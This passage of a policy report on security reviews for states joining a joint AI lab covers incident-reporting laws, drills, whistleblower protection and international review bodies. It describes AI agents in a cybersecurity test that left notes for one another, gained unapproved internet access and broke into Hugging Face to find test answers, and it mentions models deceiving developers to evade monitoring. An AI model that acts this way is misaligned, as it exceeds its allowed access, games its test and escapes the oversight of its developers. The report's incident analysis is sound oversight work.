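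The information on the New York and Illinois penalties comes from two alerts by the law firm Morrison Foerster, *New York Amends the RAISE Act* and *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. The EU figure comes from The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%...* (2026).

The American laws hardly cover the theft of weights. Under SB 53, unauthorised access to or copying of weights is a critical safety incident only if it results in death or bodily injury, so a spy could copy a whole model without triggering a report. Illinois uses the same definition, and Morrison Foerster's comparison of the three states gives only that one. The EU code does cover theft, and allows five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach, including any transfer of weights out of secure storage by an intruder or by the model itself.

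The American definition also covers loss of control over a model, but again only if it causes death or injury. It includes a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially increased risk of catastrophe. The laws define catastrophe as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or more than $1 billion in damage. The EU's five-day rule applies to cyberattacks involving a model, even if no one is injured.

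A candidate that copied the American laws word for word would leave the members with further gaps. The duty to report falls on whoever trained the model, so a state that only stored the joint lab's weights would have no duty to report. The Illinois definition of a developer covers only people, companies and other nongovernmental bodies, which appears to exclude a government laboratory. SB 53 lets officials share reports with the legislature, the governor, the federal government and state agencies, but does not provide for sharing them with another country.

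Reporting deadlines affect only the incidents a company detects, so a strict deadline combined with poor monitoring produces few reports. SB 53's penalties add little pressure because they apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million, for whom a $1 million fine is less than 0.2% of a year's revenue. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) objects that the law has no systematic way to verify compliance, so enforcement will depend on press reports, whistleblower tips and the attorney general's suspicions.

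Illinois law addresses part of this problem. From 2028, large developers must hire an independent auditor every year to check whether they follow their own safety frameworks. Those frameworks must describe how the developers identify and respond to critical safety incidents, so an audit could reveal weak detection. The auditor may see all material reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted documents, though the developer can require the auditor to read them on its premises and take no copies. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee can't depend on the result. A joint lab could use similar terms for its own reviewers.

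### The incidents of 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was running in a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, to look for answers to the test. Mission Local reports that about 1,200 agents found an unauthorised message board and 700 joined the attack. The table is based on OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026).

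| Date | Event | Who knew |
|---|---|---|
| 12 May | An agent leaves a note for other agents on an internal OpenAI server | Apparently nobody |
| 26 May | Agents reach the internet through the server | One OpenAI team, by the end of May |
| 4–5 July | The agents' activity causes an outage, and OpenAI opens a security incident | OpenAI's security staff, who miss its wider significance |
| 9–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face | Hugging Face, which detects the intrusion that week |
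| 16 July | Hugging Face announces the attack, having informed law enforcement | The public, but not whose agents they were |
| 19–20 July | An alert leads OpenAI to its agents' activity and then to the link with Hugging Face | OpenAI and Hugging Face |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses its role | Everyone |

The victim, Hugging Face, found the break-in, and OpenAI, the company responsible, learned of its part a week after the attack ended. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) adds details from a talk OpenAI gave at a security conference. On 16 July OpenAI contacted Hugging Face to ask whether OpenAI was also affected. Four days later it asked Hugging Face to cancel some stolen credentials, and learned that Hugging Face had already cancelled them because the attackers had used them.

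Forlini (2026), in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*, compared the two companies' accounts on 29 July and found that Hugging Face, the victim, had given far more detail than OpenAI. OpenAI did not give a full account until 26 August, when it published its technical report, 36 days after it first disclosed its role.

If reviewers had examined the United States in May as if it were a candidate, they would have found a reporting law, an office to receive reports and legal protection for whistleblowers in California, OpenAI's home state. But nobody had filed a report of escaped agents, even though the agents were already leaving each other notes. In the last days of May, reviewers could have learned about the unapproved internet access from one team at OpenAI, but they would have needed to know which team to ask.

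The law did not require a report afterwards either. Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at California's Office of Emergency Services, told a hearing on 10 August that the attack "did not meet the threshold" of SB 53, according to Mission Local. Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar escapes within days of OpenAI, and these didn't trigger the law either, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. The EU's five-day rule seems to fit better, though some lawyers argue that the AI Act exempts such tests because they are research, according to The Next Web's *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports* (2026).

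Even if SB 53 had covered the attack, the deadline would have depended on what counts as discovery. If the reporting period had started at the end of May, when one team saw agents on the internet, OpenAI would have had to report by mid-June, weeks before the break-in. If it had started on 20 July, OpenAI would have had until 4 August. A candidate's law should therefore say whose knowledge starts the reporting period. Starting it when the first employee sees the signs would be safest for the members, but it would also produce many false alarms.

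By 16 October, OpenAI had published 19 cases of misbehaviour by its agents, most of them from May or June, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents...* (2026). The public learned of these cases from OpenAI, after the event. A review in May would have missed the cases that had not happened yet and would probably have found no public trace of the others. The 19 cases do not show that OpenAI's agents are worse than those of a company that has published none, because that company may have looked less hard.

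In June, an OpenAI agent breached a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and nobody told the Australian government until September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable". A review of Australia in May would have taken place before the breach. If the reviewers had returned in August, officials could have told them in good faith that they knew of no such breach. A review of the United States in May could have found that California's law did not require a developer to tell a foreign government when its agent had breached that government's systems.

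### Drills, files and interviews

Reviewers can test much of a reporting system before they need it.

| Claim | What reviewers could do | Likely grade | What they would still take on trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| A law that covers weight theft and AI incidents | Read it and put invented cases to officials | Observed | No secret exemptions |
| An office that takes reports at any hour | Send a test report at night | Tested | The same staffing next year |
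| Staff who notice incidents | Plant some | Tested | Equal attention to unfamiliar kinds |
| A complete register of incidents | Compare it with an independent list | Corroborated in part | No incidents missing from both |
| Safety for people who report | Check what happened to earlier whistleblowers | Observed | No quiet retaliation |
| Reports to members even when embarrassing | Study past cases | Taken on trust | Nearly the whole claim |

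In a drill, reviewers plant harmless incidents and wait to see whether anyone reports them. They might send a large file of random numbers from a protected machine to an outside server, or have an AI agent contact a forbidden address. One or two officials would know about the drill, as would a contact in each member government so that nobody abroad reacts to a false alarm.

Drills can supply the two missing shares in the reporting equation. Suppose reviewers plant ten incidents, and staff notice six and report three of those. The candidate then seems to detect 60% of incidents and report half of what it detects. If it reported nine real incidents last year, the true number was probably around

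9 ÷ (0.6 × 0.5) = 30

This figure is rough because it is based on only ten planted incidents. The 95% confidence interval for the detection rate is 26% to 88%. Real intruders also try harder than reviewers to stay hidden.

Some of the planted incidents should be ambiguous. OpenAI opened a security incident the day after its server failed, because an outage is hard to miss. An agent with unapproved internet access looked less urgent, and more than seven weeks passed between the first team noticing it and the alert that led OpenAI to uncover the attack. Reviewers should record separately how long staff took to notice, understand and report each incident, because each delay would need a different fix.

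The members would also want a faster warning than the laws provide. Willison reports that the agents had a foothold on one part of Hugging Face's system and gained administrator control of several clusters of machines in under 13 hours. An attack that fast could take over other members' systems well before a 72-hour reporting deadline. The EU code separates the first report from the full account, with updates at least every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident. A joint lab could adopt the same stages but ask for a one-line warning within hours.

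Reviewers can also start from an incident they already know about and trace it through the candidate's files. They would ask who noticed it, whom that person told and when, and check the answers against computer logs. Old files are often incomplete. The EU code warns that information may be scattered or overwritten by the time a developer becomes aware of an incident. It asks developers to keep their documentation for at least five years.

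An investigation at OpenAI shows that outside investigators can work quickly. Two staff members of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, worked on OpenAI's premises for a total of six days, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). The report states that OpenAI redacted nothing important to the report's conclusions, except where noted. A joint lab should require a similar statement, since readers can't otherwise tell whether a redaction matters.

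The Decoder reports that METR thinks a full investigation could take weeks or months. It would cover which safeguards were active, whether the agents deceived people or colluded, whether particular training runs caused the behaviour, and whether the planned fixes address the cause. The narrower inquiry that METR suggests as a first step could be enough for reviewers who only want to know how well a candidate reports incidents.

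Access of this kind is becoming more common. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Building Trust in AI Is Critical to the Frontier's Future* reports that in September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI committed to giving outside evaluators the same access as employees and letting them publish without company edits, apart from limited redactions. But it also notes that AI companies have often paid the same evaluators for other work and hired away their staff. Members should ask about such ties for any evaluator whose report the candidate offers as evidence.

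Interviews are most useful with people far from the top. At OpenAI, a team knew something in May that the leaders handling the July outage did not know. Reviewers could separately ask an engineer, a shift manager and the head of security to describe the last three things that went wrong. If the engineer mentions an event that the head of security has never heard of, the reviewers have found a gap in reporting.

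### Comparing two lists

To estimate how many incidents a candidate has missed or left out, reviewers can use the method that worked for smuggling cases. They need the candidate's register and a second list that someone else compiled, perhaps from victims, security companies and members' own agencies. Suppose the register has 40 incidents, the other list has 30, and 12 are on both. The register then contains 12 of the 30 incidents that others found, or 40%. If it contains the same share of all incidents, the total is

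40 ÷ (12 ÷ 30) = 100

The two lists together contain 40 + 30 − 12 = 58 different incidents, so about 42 of the estimated 100 are on neither. Because the lists share only 12 incidents, chance alone gives the total a 95% confidence interval of about 65 to 130. Mistakes in matching the lists add to the uncertainty. If two of the 12 pairs were really separate incidents, the estimated total would rise to 120.

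As with the smuggling cases, the lists are usually linked, because both tend to include the same conspicuous incidents. This increases the overlap between them and makes the estimate too low. Suppose there are 160 incidents, 60 of them conspicuous and 100 quiet. The register includes half of the conspicuous ones and 10% of the quiet ones, which makes 30 + 10 = 40. The other list includes 40% of the conspicuous ones and 6% of the quiet ones, which makes 24 + 6 = 30. About 12 conspicuous incidents will be on both lists, and probably no quiet ones. The reviewers would see the same figures as before and estimate 100 incidents instead of 160, so they would think the register more complete than it is.

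Public lists are often linked more obviously. For example, the AI Incident Database's entry on the Hugging Face attack includes OpenAI's own account and Hugging Face's disclosure as well as press reports. Comparing OpenAI's published cases with that database would therefore partly mean checking OpenAI's account against itself. Reviewers should record each entry's source and remove those that the second list took from the candidate.

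The estimate could also be too high. If staff go to a journalist only after their managers ignore them, incidents on the outside list will be less likely than others to be in the register, so the overlap will be too small. Reviewers could ask the people who supplied the outside list whether they had first reported the incidents internally.

### Incidents that a state keeps secret

Comparing two lists of incidents can't reveal a kind of incident that is missing from both. The most important examples are incidents that a government hides for intelligence reasons, which can be legitimate. If its intelligence agency discovers a foreign spy in a data centre, the agency may leave the spy in place to find out who else is involved. The agency may also know about a theft only from an intercepted message, and reporting the theft could alert the thief to the interception.

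The candidate could protect such secrets and still warn the members. It could ask them, without mentioning the spy or the intercept, not to send weights to a certain site until further notice. Reviewers can ask who may delay a full report, for how long, and whether anyone outside the intelligence service reviews the decision. They could also ask for a case that the government has since declassified and check when its allies learned of it.

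A worse case is an incident caused by the candidate's own intelligence service, such as copying the joint lab's model weights for a national project. The people best placed to detect the theft would then work for the government responsible for it. Existing laws offer little help. SB 53 excludes lawful activity of the federal government from its definition of catastrophic risk, and it directs officials to consider national security before they pass reports on. If a candidate's law has a similar exclusion, reviewers should ask its lawyers whether an intelligence operation against the joint lab would count as lawful. Removing the exclusion would help, but the members would still have to trust the service unless another member's agency detected the operation or an insider reported it.

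### Protection for people who report

SB 53 forbids frontier developers to punish certain employees who report a catastrophic danger or a breach of the law. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal channel and send monthly updates to the person who made the report. In court, the employee only has to show that the report probably contributed to the punishment. The company must then prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have acted the same way without the report. Illinois has similar protections, but New York's act has none, according to Morrison Foerster. In Europe, the experts who led the drafting of the code's safety chapter found existing protection too limited and recommended that the AI Office set up a dedicated channel.

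The Californian law's main weakness is that its new protections cover only staff responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. The first signs of the July attack appeared on a server for software packages, and an engineer who maintains such a server might not qualify. Other employees can still use California's general whistleblower law, but an event outside the reporting rules may not break any law they could cite. A candidate could avoid this problem by protecting everyone who works at the site, including cleaners and contractors.

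Reviewers can test the reporting channel by having a volunteer submit a harmless but real concern, then checking whether an answer arrives and whether the volunteer's manager finds out who sent it. They can also check how many of the last ten people who reported something still work there. Protecting people who report concerns doesn't guarantee that managers will act on them. The AI Incident Database's entry on the Hugging Face attack lists a New York Times article headlined "OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn't Doing Enough About Security".

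None of these laws was written for a joint lab. SB 53 protects employees who go to the state attorney general, a federal authority or certain people inside the company, all in the same country. An engineer who discovers that the candidate's own intelligence service has copied the weights would need to tell the other members, but in many countries that would be the crime of passing secrets to a foreign state. The candidate would have to change its law before admission so that anyone with access could lawfully report to an office of the joint lab. Reviewers could then ask twenty randomly chosen employees whether they know the office exists and how to reach it.

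## Keeping the findings separate from politics

After the reviewers check all five claims, most readers of their report will be governments that already want the candidate in or out. One member might want an ally's money and electricity for the lab, while another might want to stop a neighbour from gaining influence there. Governments are free to vote for such reasons, but the same wishes could change what they believe about the candidate's security. A generous report would not make a badly defended network any harder to break into.

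### Six points where politics can enter

| Point | What could go wrong | Safeguard | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Criteria | The founders write rules that only their friends can meet | Publish the criteria before any state applies, and test present members too | Rules become outdated, and a founder may fail |
| Reviewers | Allies or rivals of the candidate do the grading | Permanent staff, and mixed teams with recusal | Salaries, and fewer experts to choose from |
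| Intelligence | A member makes an accusation that nobody else can check | Treat it as a lead to investigate | Some true warnings won't count as findings |
| Wording | Diplomats soften or sharpen the text | A grade of evidence for every finding, and a right of reply | Blunt categories and slower work |
| Timing | A member delays the report to avoid a decision | Deadlines for everyone | Unfinished checks |
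| Vote | Members give a security reason for a political choice | Written reasons for departing from the findings | Awkward or evasive explanations |

A criterion can look technical even if the founders wrote it with particular countries in mind. For example, they could require a candidate to have exchanged secret material with one of them for at least ten years. That requirement has some connection with security, but it would let in their old allies and hardly anyone else. If the members publish the criteria before any state applies, they can't adjust them to suit an applicant. But fixed criteria become outdated, and attackers' abilities have recently changed within months. The members could therefore fix the questions but let the reviewers attack with the strongest AI model available at the time of the review.

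Members are less likely to set unreasonable criteria if they have to meet them too. In the UN's Universal Periodic Review (UPR), states examine one another's human rights records. UPR Info (2026), an organisation that follows the process, proposes that a state that hasn't completed its own review should not take part in reviews of others. But according to Lane (2026), the UPR has failed to cover every state on several occasions because states withdrew or didn't cooperate. A joint AI lab could have the same problem with its strongest member. In Forethought's design, the United States would hold a majority of the votes, so the other members could hardly force it to open its data centres.

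Recusal, in which a reviewer steps aside because of a conflict of interest, quickly reduces the number of countries that can supply reviewers when a lab has few members. Suppose a lab has 12 member countries. If three are allies of the candidate, two are rivals, and three more have no specialists to lend, only four are left to supply the whole team. The members could require recusal only of those who grade the evidence, and let an ally's engineers help with the measurements as long as someone from another country repeats a few of them.

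Vague wording also leaves room for politics. Two governments can agree that "some concerns remain about export enforcement" while one means a minor fault and the other a reason for rejection. A finding such as "tested: customs officers stopped 4 of 20 disguised crates" is harder to interpret in such different ways. The candidate should be able to reply to each finding, and the reviewers should print the reply beside it instead of negotiating a sentence that satisfies both sides.

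A member that doesn't want to vote against an important country can in effect refuse it admission by repeatedly asking for one more inspection. A deadline prevents this if the report goes out on the agreed date, with any unfinished checks marked as taken on trust. When several states apply at once, the order of review matters too. The UN Human Rights Council drew lots to decide when it would review each state, so states could not bargain over the order.

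Members don't have to follow the findings, but they should explain in writing why they depart from them. This should apply when they admit a candidate with a serious weakness as well as when they reject one with a good report, because they will probably be more tempted to overlook an ally's faults. Some explanations will be evasive, but the evasion would at least be easier to see if members used a form to list the findings they dispute separately from any reasons unrelated to the findings.

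### How the Financial Action Task Force evaluates a country

The Financial Action Task Force (FATF) sets international standards against money laundering and the financing of terrorism and weapons proliferation. Officials from some member states evaluate the others in what FATF calls a mutual evaluation. Any potential new member must also undergo one, under the same procedure (FATF 2022), so FATF has long experience of something like a pre-admission review. FATF began using its present procedures in 2024 (FATF 2024) and last amended them in June 2026, according to its website, so some of the intervals below, which come from the 2022 text, may have changed.

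| Stage | Time | What the country can do |
|---|---|---|
| Preparation | Starts at least 8 months before the visit | Send its laws, figures and account of its risks |
| Visit | 13 to 16 working days | Answer questions |
| First draft | 6 weeks to write, 4 for comments | Comment |
| Second draft | 4 weeks to write, 3 for outside reviewers | Comment again |
| Face-to-face meeting | At least 8 weeks before the plenary | Argue about what is still in dispute |
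| Circulation to all members | 6 weeks before the plenary | Have its comments sent out with the draft |
| Plenary, the meeting of all members | 3 to 4 hours | Make an opening statement |

The team usually has five or six assessors, including at least one expert each in law, finance and law enforcement. They can meet banks and other private bodies without an official in the room. The country must prove that its system works. If it misses its deadlines, the assessors can finish the report with the information they have.

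The outside reviewers come from countries other than the assessors' own. They check whether the evidence supports the ratings and whether FATF has treated similar cases alike. They cannot change the report, but both the assessors and the assessed country see their comments. When the assessors send the country a draft, they are also expected to explain which of its information they didn't use and why. A joint AI lab could easily copy all of this.

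A review before admission couldn't copy the timetable, which leaves at least 27 weeks between the visit and the plenary and takes about 15 months overall. AI models are getting better at hacking so quickly that an attack test from the visit could be useless by the time of the vote, so reviewers would have to repeat it shortly before.

FATF makes the evaluated country responsible for preventing anyone from bugging the assessors' private discussions. This rule would be unwise in a security review, where reviewers may need to discuss whether the candidate's own intelligence service might steal the weights. They should wait until they are home to have that discussion.

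### Separate ratings for law and results

FATF rates technical compliance and effectiveness separately. Technical compliance covers whether a country has the required laws and institutions, and effectiveness covers whether they work, judged against 11 intended outcomes. A country can pass a good law shortly before a visit, but building a record of convictions takes years.

A single combined rating would hide the difference between a state's laws and its enforcement of them. Suppose one candidate scores 9 out of 10 for its chip export law and 3 for enforcement, while another scores 6 for both. Both average 6, but smuggling would probably be easier in the first. Separate ratings also show the members where to expect political pressure. Anyone can check the rating for the law by reading the law, but people can reasonably disagree about how well customs officers do their work. FATF's plenary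 is meant to spend most of its discussion on effectiveness.

### Who can change a rating

The plenary can change a report, including its ratings, by consensus. A few friends or enemies of the country therefore can't rewrite the assessors' text while others object. But the finished document belongs to the whole organisation and is "not simply a report by the assessors". If nearly all the members have a reason to favour a country, and nobody cares enough to object, they can still soften the report.

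A joint AI lab could separate findings from politics more strictly than FATF does. FATF's members need to agree on a common text because it determines how closely they monitor the country afterwards. The lab's members will vote on admission anyway, so they don't need to edit the findings first and could attach dissents instead. Because technical staff also make mistakes, outside experts could send a finding back once, with written reasons. The staff would then make the final decision and share both opinions with the members.

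### Pakistan and the grey list

FATF also keeps a "grey list" of countries that are under increased monitoring and have agreed to fix serious faults by a deadline. Since FATF put Pakistan on the list in 2018, Pakistan has accused India of using the organisation against it.

Indian ministers have made this accusation easy to believe. In 2019 the finance minister, Arun Jaitley, told reporters that India would ask FATF to move Pakistan to its blacklist, according to The Pioneer's *India politicising FATF proceedings against Pakistan*. Pakistan's Foreign Office objected that India also co-chaired the regional group that reviewed Pakistan's progress, according to The Express Tribune. In July 2021 the foreign minister, S. Jaishankar, told members of India's governing party that Pakistan was on the grey list "due to us", according to Dawn, a Pakistani newspaper citing India's Hindustan Times.

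There is also a strong case that India did not control the outcome. RUSI's *Financial Crime Country Lists in a Fragmenting World Order*, a commentary from a British defence think tank, concludes that the process had become highly politicised, but it also reports that Turkey was apparently the only one of 39 members to support taking Pakistan off the list at one meeting. India could hardly have controlled all the rest. A minister speaking to his own party also has an obvious reason to exaggerate his influence. And India could not prevent FATF from removing Pakistan in October 2022.

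The argument continued in June 2026, when an Indian official, Vivek Aggarwal, became FATF's vice president. India's foreign ministry called this a "major win for India", according to ANI's *Major Win for India as Vivek Aggarwal Becomes FATF Vice President* (2026). Later that month, India's representative at the UN described FATF's work as technical and evidence-based and suggested that its critics often fear scrutiny, as IANS's *India backs FATF, rebuts Pakistan's attacks on anti-terror financing body* (2026) reports. A speaker in RUSI's *No vice president can add a country to the FATF Grey List* (2026) pointed out on Pakistani television that no president or vice president can move a country on or off the grey list.

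Recent FATF listings don't appear to simply target anyone's enemies. In February, FATF (2026) listed Kuwait, which hosts American troops, and Papua New Guinea. In June it added Iraq and Bosnia and Herzegovina and removed Algeria and Namibia, which it said had completed their plans. Showing equal treatment, though, would require comparing the listed countries with unlisted ones that had equally serious faults and more influential allies.

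FATF makes participants disclose conflicts of interest and treats members of its regional review groups as independent experts. These rules didn't persuade Pakistan that its review was impartial, and they probably wouldn't have persuaded any country in the same position. If India had stepped aside from Pakistan's review, FATF would have been short one co-chair, but its critics wouldn't have had their best argument. A joint AI lab should therefore require recusal for obvious conflicts of interest, even if it trusts the people involved.

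### Auditors who work for the organisation

The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency, relies more on its own employees. Its staff lead audits of how well states oversee their airlines and airports, and member states lend experts to fill out the teams. Auditors use the same list of questions in every state, and ICAO publishes each state's safety score.

ICAO audits states, but each government decides how to respond to a bad score. After an audit in early 2015 found serious gaps in Thailand's oversight of its airlines, Japan and South Korea stopped those airlines from adding flights. The members of a joint AI lab would choose their own responses to a review's findings in much the same way.

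Permanent staff can compare each candidate with earlier ones, and they don't return to a foreign ministry when the review ends. Between applications, they could test current members. Forty specialists at $300,000 each would cost $12 million a year, less than 0.2% of what Abecassis and colleagues expect the leading training run of 2028 to cost. Finding them may be harder than paying them, because AI companies want the same people.

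A permanent staff can still have political loyalties. The largest contributor will want its citizens in senior posts, and someone who hopes to work for that government later has a reason to please it. The members could appoint the chief reviewer for a single fixed term. They could also cap the share of staff from any one country, though the cap would sometimes mean turning away the best applicant.

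### Bias when states judge one another

The best statistics on bias come from the UN's Universal Periodic Review (UPR), in which states make recommendations to the state under review. *Promoting Compliance with Human Rights* (Carraro 2019), which compares the UPR with the UN's treaty bodies, includes pressuring a state, teaching it and accurately describing its performance among the goals of such procedures. A pre-admission review needs accuracy most, so bias matters more to it than to a procedure meant partly to apply pressure.

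Reviews by other states partly reflect the reviewed state's actual record. Cox (2019), in *State Human Rights Performance and Recommendations under the Universal Periodic Review*, compared the review's recommendations with independent human rights ratings and found that states with worse records on civil and political rights received more recommendations.

Political ties between states also affect reviews. Terman and Voeten (2018) analysed more than 40,000 recommendations and found that states were less likely to criticise their friends and allies. When they did, though, the criticised state accepted their recommendations more often than substantially identical ones from states with weaker ties. So an ally may grade the candidate's security too leniently but be well placed to persuade it to fix a fault.

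Bias also depends on the subject. Terman and Byun (2021), in *Punishment and Politicization in the International Human Rights Regime*, compared human rights issues in UPR data and found that states tended to criticise adversaries on sensitive matters that threaten a government's power and legitimacy, and to raise safer topics with friends. In an AI security review, an ally's expert might write ten pages on unpatched servers and nothing about whether the intelligence service could order staff to hand over the weights. The report would look severe but leave out the most important weakness. If reviewers had to answer every question on a fixed list for every candidate, such a gap would be obvious.

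Human rights reviews are diplomacy conducted in public, so the bias among engineers who measure a network could be much smaller. The lab could find out by having all its assessors grade the same evidence separately and comparing those from allied states with the rest. It could also use the median, the middle grade, instead of the average. Suppose nine assessors score a candidate's export enforcement out of 10. Six give it 4, and three from allied countries give it 9. The average is

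(6 × 4 + 3 × 9) ÷ 9 ≈ 5.7

The median is still 4. It would fail only if at least five of the nine were biased in the same direction, which is another reason to limit the number of allies on a team.

### A condition that no inspection could settle

Some conditions of membership have little to do with how good a state's security is. For example, Reuters' *US to Tell Partners They Must Pick Sides in AI Race* (2026) reported in August that the State Department had drafted a letter warning signatories of the AI Opportunity Statement that the United States would exclude them from its AI coalition if they also signed up to China's AI framework.

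*The US is about to tell 35 countries to choose between it* (Stanciuc, 2026) quotes the central line of a State Department draft: "To be part of everything is to be part of nothing." The draft was undated and does not name China, and Reuters could not establish when the department would send it or whether the text would change first. The framework in question is presumably the World AI Cooperation Organization. According to *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026), 29 countries agreed in July to establish it.

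Kazakhstan alarmed Washington by joining Pax Silica in June and then the Chinese framework as well. Suppose it had applied to a joint AI lab with the same rule. Reviewers could easily have confirmed the second signature, but the members could not have used an inspection to decide whether it should disqualify the country, because signing did not immediately change Kazakhstan's locks, networks or customs officers.

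*US AI take-sides push risks tech split, seen as futile gamble* (Qi and Yin, 2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, cites observers who call the American demand coercive and zero-sum. The demand has a stronger security basis than that suggests, because membership of a rival organisation could oblige a state to share technical information or bring the rival's engineers into its data centres. Reviewers can check for both by reading the membership agreement and the list of people with access. If they find neither, the remaining objection is that the members dislike the state's political ties.

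The members may still decide that this matters, and they can publish the rule as a political condition before anyone applies. A candidate could then decide whether to accept it before spending a year on new buildings and foreign inspections. Bean notes in *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica* that critics call Pax Silica's membership inconsistent because it leaves out important countries such as Canada and Mexico. Without published conditions, outsiders can't tell whether a country failed a test, refused a demand or was never invited.

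### Whether trust in an ally can be technical

Keeping politics out of the report may exclude what matters most. The greatest dangers to a joint lab include a government copying the weights for itself or hiding an embarrassing theft, and reviewers can do little more than trust its promises not to. A hostile state with excellent engineers could get better grades than a close ally with old equipment. Most governments would still rather share secrets with the ally, and they would have good reasons, since forty years of keeping each other's secrets is evidence that a three-week visit can't produce.

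Even the technical part of the review involves political choices. Somebody has to decide whether the candidate must withstand only criminals or also the most capable intelligence agencies, and how many missing chips are too many. These decisions depend on what the members fear and how much they are willing to spend.

Combining the technical judgement of a state's security and the political judgement of whether to admit it in one report makes both worse. A member could block a rival by calling its network weak, and the rival might then spend heavily on repairs that would never have changed the vote. Members could also hide an ally's real faults behind general expressions of confidence. Once a few candidates noticed this, candidates would have little reason to believe the reviewers or show them anything.

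How much a clean report should reassure a member depends on what share of serious weaknesses the review would find and how likely the member thought a serious weakness was before the review. The reviewers should estimate the share, since it is a technical matter. Each member has to estimate the likelihood for itself, because that depends partly on what it thinks of the candidate's government.

If the reviewers let their distrust of the candidate's government affect the findings, the members will count that distrust twice. For example, if the reviewers understate how thorough their review was, as if it would have found only 20% of weaknesses, the first member's final estimate will be 26% instead of 15%, even though its original estimate of 30% already allowed for that government's character.

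Reviewers should therefore report facts about a candidate's past conduct, such as whether it broke a technology agreement in the last ten years, but not predict its future conduct. The members should judge whether it will keep this agreement, in a separate document under their own names. According to Tanner and colleagues, the co-chairs of the UN's scientific panel on AI declined to recommend policies in 2026 because they thought this would politicise the panel's evidence. The reviewers likewise should not say whether to admit the candidate.

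Separating the findings from politics won't stop a member from citing "concerns about network security" when its real objection is an old border dispute. But if the report graded the network as tested and sound, the other members would see that the objection contradicted the findings. If the member stated its political doubts openly, the others could respond with suitable terms, such as staged entry, whereas a false technical objection would lead engineers to repair something that already works.

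### Intelligence the candidate cannot answer

Suppose a member's intelligence agency warns that the head of the candidate's vetting service is a foreign spy. The agency won't explain how it knows, because that could expose an informant. The candidate can't answer an accusation it hasn't seen, and the other members can't judge whether the source is reliable. But if they ignore the warning, they could be letting in another spy like Herman Simm, the Estonian defence official who passed NATO secrets to Russia.

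Secret sources can be badly wrong. In February 2003 the United States told the UN Security Council that Iraq had mobile laboratories for making biological weapons. The claim came largely from one informant, who had been questioned by German intelligence and later admitted that he had lied. Few of the governments listening could check his account. Two agencies that give the same warning may also be relying on the same informant, so the members should ask whether the agencies' sources are separate before treating the second warning as confirmation.

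The safest way to use an intelligence agency's warning is to decide where reviewers should look. If an agency believes that a warehouse holds undeclared chips, reviewers can visit it at short notice along with nine ordinary sites, which makes it harder for the candidate to work out what prompted the visit. If they find chips, the report can rely on what they observed and leave the agency out. This works for warehouses and network cables, but much less well for a spy, who may leave no physical evidence.

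If the reviewers can't confirm the warning, they could ask the agency to approve a short summary that the candidate can answer, such as "a senior official has undeclared contacts abroad". Some British courts go further and use special advocates, lawyers with a security clearance who see secret evidence and challenge it for someone who may not see it. A joint lab could keep a few special advocates on call. But they generally can't discuss the evidence with the person they represent once they have seen it, so they might miss an innocent explanation that the candidate could have given.

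The reviewers should not lower a finding's grade because of evidence they haven't seen. The other members would have to take an allied agency's accusation on trust. The same applies to reassurance, since a member that wants a friendly state admitted may say that its agency has found nothing wrong. Governments can still consider both when they vote, and they could state in their written reasons that they relied on secret information without revealing it. If the lab kept a sealed record of these warnings, it could check years later how many had been right, although this might make agencies more reluctant to give them.

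### Who keeps the report

A thorough review produces a file that could help someone attack the candidate. Managed access keeps some secrets out, but the file would still list unfixed security flaws, the layout of guarded rooms and the names of people with access. If the lab also tests its current members, its office would hold a similar file on each of them, and a single break-in could expose every file.

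The number of readers matters a great deal. Suppose ten officials in each of 12 governments read the full file, and each has an independent 1% chance of leaking it. The chance of at least one leak is

1 − 0.99^120 ≈ 70%

With six readers it is about 6%. These figures are only illustrative, but they show why the members should not circulate the file like an ordinary diplomatic paper.

FATF treats everything produced during an evaluation as confidential except the final report, which is public. Participants sign an agreement before they see the documents, and nobody may release them without the consent of FATF and the evaluated country. Publishing the final report makes sense for money laundering, because publicity puts pressure on governments to improve. ICAO publishes its safety scores but keeps its full reports on airport security confidential, because a list of gaps would help anyone planning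 an attack. A security review for a joint AI lab has more in common with ICAO's security audits than with FATF's evaluations.

The members could get a version that gives each claim's grade, what the reviewers did, how serious any faults are and what must still be taken on trust. The public could get a page with the date, the criteria and the list of claims examined. The full file could stay in the candidate's country, where the lab's reviewers could read it in a guarded room. They would take home only its cryptographic fingerprint, to detect any later change to the file.

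If the candidate destroys a file, perhaps during a dispute about whether it had hidden a fault, a fingerprint can't restore it. The reviewers could also keep an encrypted copy and divide the key among, say, five members, any three of whom could open it. The candidate would have to accept that three governments could read its weaknesses without its permission. If it objects, the five key holders could include a neutral country that it chooses, or the rules could require the candidate's own part of the key to open the copy until it joins.

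The members should also agree in advance when to destroy the file. After a second test, details of a repaired fault are of little use to the members but may still help an attacker who finds the same fault elsewhere. A rejected candidate has the strongest claim to have every copy deleted, but it can't verify the deletion, because a government could photograph a page and keep the image for years.

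## Terms of admission for claims that cannot be checked

However thorough the review, the members will not know for certain when they vote whether the candidate has a hidden data centre, a spy in its vetting service or a plan to copy the weights. They can still decide what to share with the candidate, in what order, and what it would lose by breaking its commitments. Their choice of where to keep the weights has the largest effect.

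### Central custody or national copies

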